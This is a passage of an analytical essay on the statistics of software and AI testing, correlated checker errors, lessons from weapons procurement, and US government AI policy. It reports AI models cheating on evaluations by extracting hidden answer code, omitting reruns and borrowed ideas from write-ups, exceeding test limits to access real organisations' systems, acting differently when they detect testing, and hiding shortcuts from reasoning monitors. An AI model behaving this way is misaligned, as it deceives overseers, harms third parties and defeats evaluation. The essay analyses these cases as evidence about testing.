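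Butler and Finelli's title overstates their case a little. They show that if a program receives one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 16 days. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number of clean runs needed to show a failure rate of one in a billion at about three billion. At 1,000 runs a second, a computer would finish in five weeks. Revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, but they say the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the method for checking each answer. Three billion runs on a simulator that gets the radar slightly wrong do not show how the program will handle a real radar. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever proposing a fixed limit on what testing can show.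 The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

Regulators have handled the limits of testing in different ways. British guidelines told nuclear engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that 30,000 tests without a failure could support. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while the aviation standard gives no guidance on models for predicting reliability because its writers lacked confidence in the models' results. Aviation regulators rely on good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that these regulators in effect demand a very low failure rate, then certify the software by a method that cannot show it.

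### When real use differs from the test

So far we have assumed that the trials come from the same mix of cases as real use. That assumption is often wrong, and running more trials does not fix it.

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 20% of unusual ones. If a share *s* of real cases is unusual, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-s)\times 0.001 + s\times 0.2$$

When 5% of cases are unusual, the system fails in about 1.1% of uses. Testers who try only ordinary cases have a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 600 trials. They would report an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, less than half the true rate. If they had drawn the 600 trials from real use, about 30 would have been unusual, and the chance of seeing no failures would have been roughly 1 in 700.

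The overall failure rate passes 0.5% once 2% of cases are unusual. An adversary who discovers the weakness can make unusual cases much more common. If half of all cases are unusual, the system fails one time in ten, and if all of them are, it fails one time in five, even though its code has not changed. This is the statistical version of Parnas's point about decoys. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test also breaks the assumption that test results predict performance in real use.

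The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. Engineers had taken the unit's software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the engine lit, a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion grew too large for the software to convert. The unit shut down, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The calculation that failed served no purpose after liftoff. The engineers had apparently kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

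The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, including under environmental stress beyond what Ariane 5 required. That would have given a bracket or a valve a margin of safety, but nobody had tested the software with Ariane 5's flight path, which was missing from the unit's specification. The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. Similarly, the Patriot system that failed at Dhahran because of a clock error had been reliable in the short deployments its designers planned for.

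*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a newer method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next case will produce a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. A plain failure count does not estimate this risk. The limit falls as testing goes on, and testers can stop once it is low enough. But the simplest version of the method assumes that every test case comes from one unchanging source, so the limit does not account for conditions in real use that the source leaves out.

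### Two checkers with the same blind spot

People often respond to an unreliable checker by adding a second one. If each checker misses 1% of bad outputs and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 1 bad output in 10,000. If they miss the same outputs, the pair still misses 1%, so the second checker adds nothing.

Ariane 5 carried a spare measuring unit in case the main one failed, but both ran identical software and stopped at almost the same moment. The inquiry board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A spare usually protects against those, but not against a design mistake, because every copy has the same mistake.

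Having separate teams write separate programs helps less than one might hope, because some cases are hard for everybody. For example, two programs with no code in common might each fail in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 20% of unusual ones. If 5% of cases are unusual, each program fails about 1.1% of the time. The chance that both fail in an unusual case is 20% of 20%, or 4%, so they fail together in about 0.2% of all cases. That is nearly 17 times the 0.012% one would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

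In an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Ordinary testing can easily miss these shared failures. In an example Butler and Finelli give, two versions make the same mistake once in ten million hours, so testers could watch for a century and probably never see it. If they then assumed the versions failed independently, they would rate the combined system hundreds of times safer than it is. Still, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions makes a system somewhat more reliable than using a single one.

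AI models that check other AI models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model-based judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged about 0.21. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the amount of independent evidence is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

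which comes to about 3.5 judges instead of ten. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Two earlier studies, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that better models make more similar mistakes.

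A checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, they doubled the independent evidence. But a majority vote of that mixed group was right slightly less often than a vote of the three leading models alone.

### What can add to testing

If testing covers only some conditions, an institution can restrict the system to those conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying an AI system only for a stated range of inputs and a stated maximum failure rate. It treats that maximum as a choice for society, like aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, rather than something engineers can calculate. The Ariane Board wanted every critical device to come with stated operating limits, which would have revealed the mismatch with the rocket's new flight path.

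Limits work only if someone can recognize cases outside them. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the unusual cases in the earlier example and sends them to a person. The system then fails in about 0.2% of the cases it still handles, down from 1.1%. A filter that tends to miss the same cases the system gets wrong would help much less. Engineers can also design a system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable, for instance by adding a simple, separate shutdown mechanism, as in British nuclear practice.

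Engineers can sometimes prove that part of a program is correct and test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows how much testing this saves. If a proof covers all but one case in 1,000, testers who want an overall failure rate below one in a billion need only show a rate below one in a million in the remaining cases. That takes about three million runs without a failure instead of three billion.

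Parnas doubted that proofs could help SDI. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines, and SDI had no trustworthy specification to check a program against. The tools have improved greatly since 1985, but the objection about specifications still holds. A perfect proof that Ariane's software met its specification would not have saved the rocket, because the specification left out the flight path. Less formal analysis can fail too. Ariane's engineers identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that led to the rocket's destruction, because they reasoned that those values could not grow too large.

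A good record with earlier products is also evidence. On Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, if a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should give the next product about a 92% chance of success. That is encouraging but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion. Different kinds of evidence can still support each other when the target is modest. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a nuclear reactor's protection system that went through licensing on engineering arguments. The power company volunteered a separate statistical test to show that the system failed less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

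An institution can also gather evidence by expanding real use gradually. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 uses would produce about three failures, which many organizations could survive and learn from. Going straight to a million uses could produce 3,000.

Building trust through a record of early use works only if those uses include the difficult conditions and each failure is small enough to recover from. It is also hard to build a long record for software that keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. An enemy may also wait to attack until the system matters. SDI could not have used this approach, because its first real use would have been in a nuclear war.

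Many jobs don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as an example. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately reliable robot would often reduce the risk to patients, and ordinary testing can show that a robot is that reliable.

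## Which lessons from weapons carry over to AI?

Most uses of AI are more like robotic surgery than missile defense, because people can test the system on real cases before depending on it. The habits that weapons buyers learned from their mistakes should therefore be easier to apply. Five recur in the American record: maturing a technology before committing to it, testing it in real conditions, having someone other than the seller test it, continuing to measure its performance after deployment, and keeping the power to refuse it.

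All five lessons apply to AI in some form. Outside testing and continued measurement matter at least as much for AI as they did for weapons. The rule about maturity works only if a buyer applies it to each job separately.

### How a trained model differs from a gun

Testers checked the Sergeant York against 163 contract specifications, all for one job. A large language model, the kind of AI behind most current chatbots and coding tools, may draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question within a minute, and nobody wrote a requirement for each of those tasks.

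Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples. They don't write down its behavior in advance, so they have to find out by experiment what it does. Buyers have to decide what counts as a good answer in their own work before testing can start.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Hong (2026) had reported tests of GPT-6.2 Astra for the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* If a supplier replaces its model every four months and a thorough trial takes three, the results describe the newest version for only one month in four.

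Unlike a missile, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and respond differently. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developers. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the same problem among its limitations.

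Many AI tests cost almost nothing, which is a large advantage over weapons testing. The Army managed 51 valid trials in the Sergeant York's operational test. Even if the gun had passed all 51, the Army could have ruled out only a failure rate above about 6%. A company can put 30,000 short questions to a model and have a computer mark the answers.

The advantage shrinks when a person has to grade the outputs. If an expert needs an hour to check each one, 600 trials take 15 working weeks. Long tasks, the kind AI has most recently begun to do, are also expensive to run.

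### Mature before committing

Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the Pentagon's and NASA's readiness scale in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022). Their version has ten levels, from 0 for first principles, through 4 for a proof of concept, to 9 for deployment. A project passes a review before each step up, and its team keeps a "card" recording the system's purpose, data and known weaknesses. Projects can also move backward by design. For example, if a deployed model starts receiving data unlike its training data, the team may return it to an earlier level for rework.

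This suits a team building one model for one product. It is harder to apply to a general model, which might be at level 9 as a chatbot and level 4 as a way to check insurance claims. GAO's rule that a level describes a technology in a particular use still works, but the buyer has to rate the model for a particular job, version and set of instructions. Lavin and colleagues support their scale with example projects, which are weaker evidence than GAO's already shaky comparison of 52 weapon programs.

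The developers of the most capable models have taken a different approach. In its August report, Anthropic argues from eight claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intended. One claim is that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic also sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. These arguments may help a government worried about catastrophe, but they offer little help to a hospital that wants to know whether the model summarizes referral letters correctly.

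Committing to AI can also cost much less than committing to a weapon. A firm that pays for a model by the month can try an immature one and cancel if it doesn't work. The lesson about maturity therefore applies mainly to commitments that are hard to undo, such as laying off the people who used to do the work or building other systems around the model. Requiring a model to pass a strict readiness review before a one-month trial would mostly cause delay.

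### Test in real conditions

Model developers have a strong incentive to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests that customers use to compare products. Gemini 4 scored well on them when Google released it, but some Google employees told Bloomberg that it was weaker at real coding, according to Bao Yilong of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google called the claim inaccurate, and another employee told Bloomberg that people inside the company broadly agreed the model was among the best. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from benchmark scores, because both sides accept that the scores were good.

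Benchmarks also leave out the users. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes an experiment by Google DeepMind researchers on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 67.4% of them normally and 36.0% when the researchers added plausible but wrong advice from the user. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. Real users often give wrong advice, so a buyer who saw only the 67.4% figure could badly overestimate the model.

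Some models also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR defines this as cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that solved 60 of 100 tasks properly and passed another 20 by cheating would score 80% if those 20 counted as successes, 60% if they counted as failures and 75% if the testers dropped them. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it counted cheating, much as the Patriot's success rate depended on the Army's scoring.

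A realistic test of an AI agent can hurt bystanders, which complicates the obvious remedy of making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer allows that access by default, which makes its tests safer but a little less realistic.

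The old lesson applies almost unchanged to AI that does one narrow job in a weapon. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two uncrewed boats had collided in a US Navy test off California, after one stalled and the other hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier incident, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' source blamed a mix of software failures and human error. Ordinary sea trials exposed these faults before anyone depended on the boats in a war.

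Some of the good results come from combat. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before the drone reaches its target, and Ukrainian units have used software that keeps the drone on course without the link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Those figures don't come from a controlled trial, and the Patriot's record is a good reason to be careful with wartime success rates. But the estimated gain is so large that even a much smaller one would justify using the software, and an army that insisted on a peacetime test program first would have kept losing most of its drones.

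### Separate the tester from the seller

AI needs outside testers as much as weapons do, and its testers have a weaker position. The Pentagon's independent test office has a legal right to a program's data and a duty to report to Congress. METR relies on donors for money and on the companies for access. Its terms varied a good deal during 2026:

| METR review | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
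|---|---|---|
| June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| October, Anthropic's case on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| November, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did |

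Access improved over the year. In mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). But better access also meant there was more to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

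The outside reviews were still useful. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

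A conclusion that depends on an AI system's abilities being limited holds only while they stay limited. A month later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR and Anthropic also differed about a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its August report announces updates to two of its thresholds. The updates may be improvements, but Congress learned from the Nunn-McCurdy Act that a limit constrains an organization much less when that organization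 can revise the baseline.

Unlike a weapon, an AI model often writes the report on its own work, which creates a conflict of interest. Epoch AI encountered this problem when it gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after they adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

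The models' write-ups gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average beat the true score by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new.

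Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, because in every case a person has to check the work, which uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

In Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the assessment of its own risks. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but it cannot replace an independent one.

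### Keep measuring after deployment

A weapon changes slowly once it is in service, but a supplier can replace an AI model within a month. Measuring performance in use is therefore more important for AI. It is also easier, because computers can record everything a model does, whereas the Patriot batteries used in the 1991 Gulf War had no built-in recorder.

Evidence from use already affects expert judgment. METR said in its March review that it was more confident that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible, but a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence if people haven't searched for them thoroughly.

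Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long an AI security incident can go unnoticed. In four security tests, testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, so METR could not have known about it in March. The incident happened in a test, not in public use, but it went undetected for about seven months even though Anthropic had the records.

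Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No weapons program could have checked its history so thoroughly. But a model reviewing records of similar models may overlook the same things they do, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of records suggests.

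Developers can also spoil a measurement by training against it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and a monitor that relied on such mentions would miss these. Someone who watched only the number of reported shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

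### Keep the power to refuse

Rejecting a product should be easier with AI than with weapons. The Army had ordered 146 guns before the first one arrived, while a firm with a monthly AI subscription can cancel without shutting down an assembly line. Rejecting the AI becomes harder as the firm loses the employees who knew how to do the job without it. In 2003, Patriot crews similarly had the authority to override the computer but too little training to know when they should.

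A buyer of AI also needs to be able to refuse updates. A manufacturer can't remotely replace a rifle that an army has accepted, but an AI vendor can replace a model that a firm has already tested and approved. The new version may be worse at the firm's job even if it is better on average.

Like the Pentagon's test office, outside AI testers such as METR can report a problem but cannot stop a company from using or selling its model. METR's view that a warning threshold might have been crossed by mid-July became public in November.

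A decision to reject AI should also have an expiry date. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A buyer who had good evidence for rejecting AI for a mathematical job in January would have needed to reconsider by autumn.

### AI has beaten most of its forecasts

The lessons above come mostly from technologies that disappointed their buyers, and AI has lately done the opposite. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results:

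| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most others) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
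| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

The third row measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that when they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

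That is a far better record than the Pentagon's. Anyone who had learned from Strategic Computing, DARPA's disappointing machine intelligence program of the 1980s, to dismiss bold claims about AI would have been badly wrong about 2026. That kind of error does harm, since people who wait for a technology to disappoint miss its benefits in the meantime. The weapons record therefore does not support a general rule that a seller's ambitious promise is probably false.

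Some forecasts did overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

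Forecasters were thus least accurate about AI's peak capabilities and more accurate about how much it would change ordinary work. This is partly because firms take time to reorganize, which slows adoption, and partly because solving a problem once is different from doing a job every day.

### One success or a thousand

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a difficult theorem on each attempt, and a computer can check every proof. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

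$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

The 499 or so failures wasted only computing time. A model that handled insurance claims correctly 1% of the time would be useless, and where mistakes are expensive, even one that was right 99% of the time may not break even.

A promise about capability is that AI can do something at least once, or under good conditions. Companies have often kept such promises lately, sometimes ahead of schedule. A promise about reliability is about how often the system fails at a given job, with that job's users and data. Even the forecasting measure in the table allows a 20% failure rate. A model that fails that often would complete a job made up of five such tasks in a row only about a third of the time, assuming the failures are independent.

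AI models can score well on capability tests and still fall short on real work. Hong gave six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capabilities index, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The National Academies suggested in 2023 that good performance on easy tasks would give users more confidence on serious ones, but a top score on an index is evidently not enough to justify that confidence.

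METR's June progress report (2026) found that AI agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. Finding security flaws is one example, because a program can confirm that an attack works. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies a lack of creativity and judgment as the current obstacle in research, where results are harder to check, but says better training may remove it. Owen and Bye likewise expect rapid change, and note that recent models do far better at their task than models from a year earlier would have.

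The effort needed to check a model's output is a better guide to where AI is ready than the difficulty of the task. A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can already benefit greatly from a model that is often wrong, and would lose by waiting for a more reliable one. A doctor who has to reread the whole patient file to check a summary gains much less from the same model.

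## How do governments now decide when to rely on AI?

In the American government, the organization that wants to use an AI system usually also decides whether it is good enough. The Pentagon's independent test office has legal powers over major weapons, though it has lost much of its staff. No office has similar powers over government AI in general.

| Rules | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can refuse | What happens after a failure |
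|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | The president and the Defense Secretary | Mostly the service or agency that wants the system | The buyer or commander, and senior officials for some autonomous weapons | Commanders answer for it |
| US civilian agencies | The White House budget office | The agency using the system | The agency, through its chief AI officer | The agency must stop a high-impact use that no longer meets the rules |
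| British defense | The Ministry of Defence | The project team and its suppliers | Named senior officers | A safety body outside the chain of command can investigate |
| White House accord | The government and the companies | Auditors the companies hire | The companies | The accord is voluntary |

### Speed as Pentagon policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's current AI strategy, a memo to its senior leaders, on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He orders the military to become an "AI-first" force by redesigning its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat a supplier's ability to meet that deadline as a main reason for choosing it. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

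Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law. The law requires operational and live-fire testing of major weapons, so the board cannot waive those tests, but it can waive most of the Pentagon's guidance on AI because that guidance is only policy.

The Pentagon will decide which AI projects to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Usage is poor evidence that a system works, especially when the Defense Secretary has ordered everyone to use AI. Mission impact is a much better measure, provided somebody compares the results with those of the old method. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding, so planners have a reason to include AI whether or not it helps.

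Other parts of the strategy fit the lessons of the weapons record quite well. Seven lead projects had six months to demonstrate something to its intended users. Hegseth also wants feedback from operators within days. He wants designs that let the Pentagon replace one supplier's component with another's, which would make it easier to reject a model.

*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Pentagon set up a group for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with $225 million. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

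Thirty days is enough time to test a model for one job. Showing that its failure rate is below about 0.5% requires checking 600 answers, which four experts could do in just under four weeks if each answer took an hour. But testing it for 50 such jobs in the same time would require 200 experts, who would have to start again when the next model came out.

### What the June memorandum added

On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broader order covering the military and the intelligence agencies. It also calls for faster adoption, but it covers testing in more detail than Hegseth's strategy. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, and the Pentagon and intelligence chiefs had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Trump also asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security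 AI, if Congress provides the money.

One clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Weapons buyers rarely had to worry about a supplier doing either. If the Pentagon enforces the clause, it can keep using a version it has tested while it examines the new one. But an official who holds back an update may miss the 30-day target.

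Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties. The memorandum is less clear about what they should do when a system goes wrong. It defines "AI incident response" to include detecting, analyzing and fixing malfunctions, but the term doesn't appear again in the public text. Trump ordered a classified annex, which may include more guidance.

The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). This criticism is hard to judge from the memorandum alone, because most of its protections depend on guidance that agencies had not yet written.

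### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a separate policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The policy covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows these weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", partly because the right amount of human control differs between a missile defense battery and a drone that hunts vehicles.

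The US Department of Defense requires testers to try autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend bases or ships, under a person's supervision, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit that description, and in 2003 Patriots killed three friendly airmen. Crews need to respond quickly in battle, but senior officials could still review the design years earlier.

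In June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

CSIS argues that the update should cover both weapons and the software that directs them. This software already combines sensor reports and suggests targets, and CSIS expects it to soon choose and attack them without a person. The proposal would close a gap if the Pentagon reviewed each drone carefully but not the program commanding a thousand of them. It would still leave out software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Automation bias makes it likely that the officer will approve nearly everything, which would give the software almost as much influence as if it fired by itself.

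### GAO's audit of responsible AI

The Pentagon's Responsible AI program covers all AI, including software not used in weapons. It grew out of ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020, which call for AI to be reliable, for example, and for people to be able to shut off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2021 the deputy secretary added six "tenets" on matters such as governance and troops' trust in AI. A 2022 plan then divided the work into 64 tasks.

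GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026, examines how far the Pentagon has carried this out. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. They told GAO the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies apply it to their own systems. The head of that office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office one level lower, under the official in charge of research and engineering. Its Responsible AI Division has to test and monitor AI, but also to speed up adoption and remove policy barriers. A good test result can serve both aims by persuading doubtful users to accept a system, but when a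 test goes badly, the division has to choose between them. The Pentagon's independent weapons testers do not face that choice.

The division is also small, with only three of its ten authorized posts filled in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan remained unfinished.

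The Pentagon council that was supposed to coordinate work on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others were handling AI while it set up its own oversight. The council has met since, but it has no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

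GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, from the Army to the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use each. The examples included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. EconoTimes gives these results:

| Question about the selected AI use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
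| Will somebody continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The four responses that identified no operational risks are perhaps the most worrying. Every useful system carries some risk, so an office that has found none has probably not looked hard enough, though an early project may not have reached that stage. Two other responses described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data and workings.

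Ten cases cannot show how common these problems are, as GAO cautions. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, finding the problem in four of them would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so it cannot show whether the push for speed has made oversight better or worse.

Still, all ten had taken at least one step to set up governance for their selected use, and nine had created oversight bodies or begun to. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

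### Can a supplier limit how the Pentagon uses its model?

Hegseth also told the department to use models free of company policies that might restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with measures the magazine calls unprecedented and coercive. One of them designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was still fighting that designation in court in October.

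The June memorandum goes further by telling agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An agency can make exceptions for up to a year.

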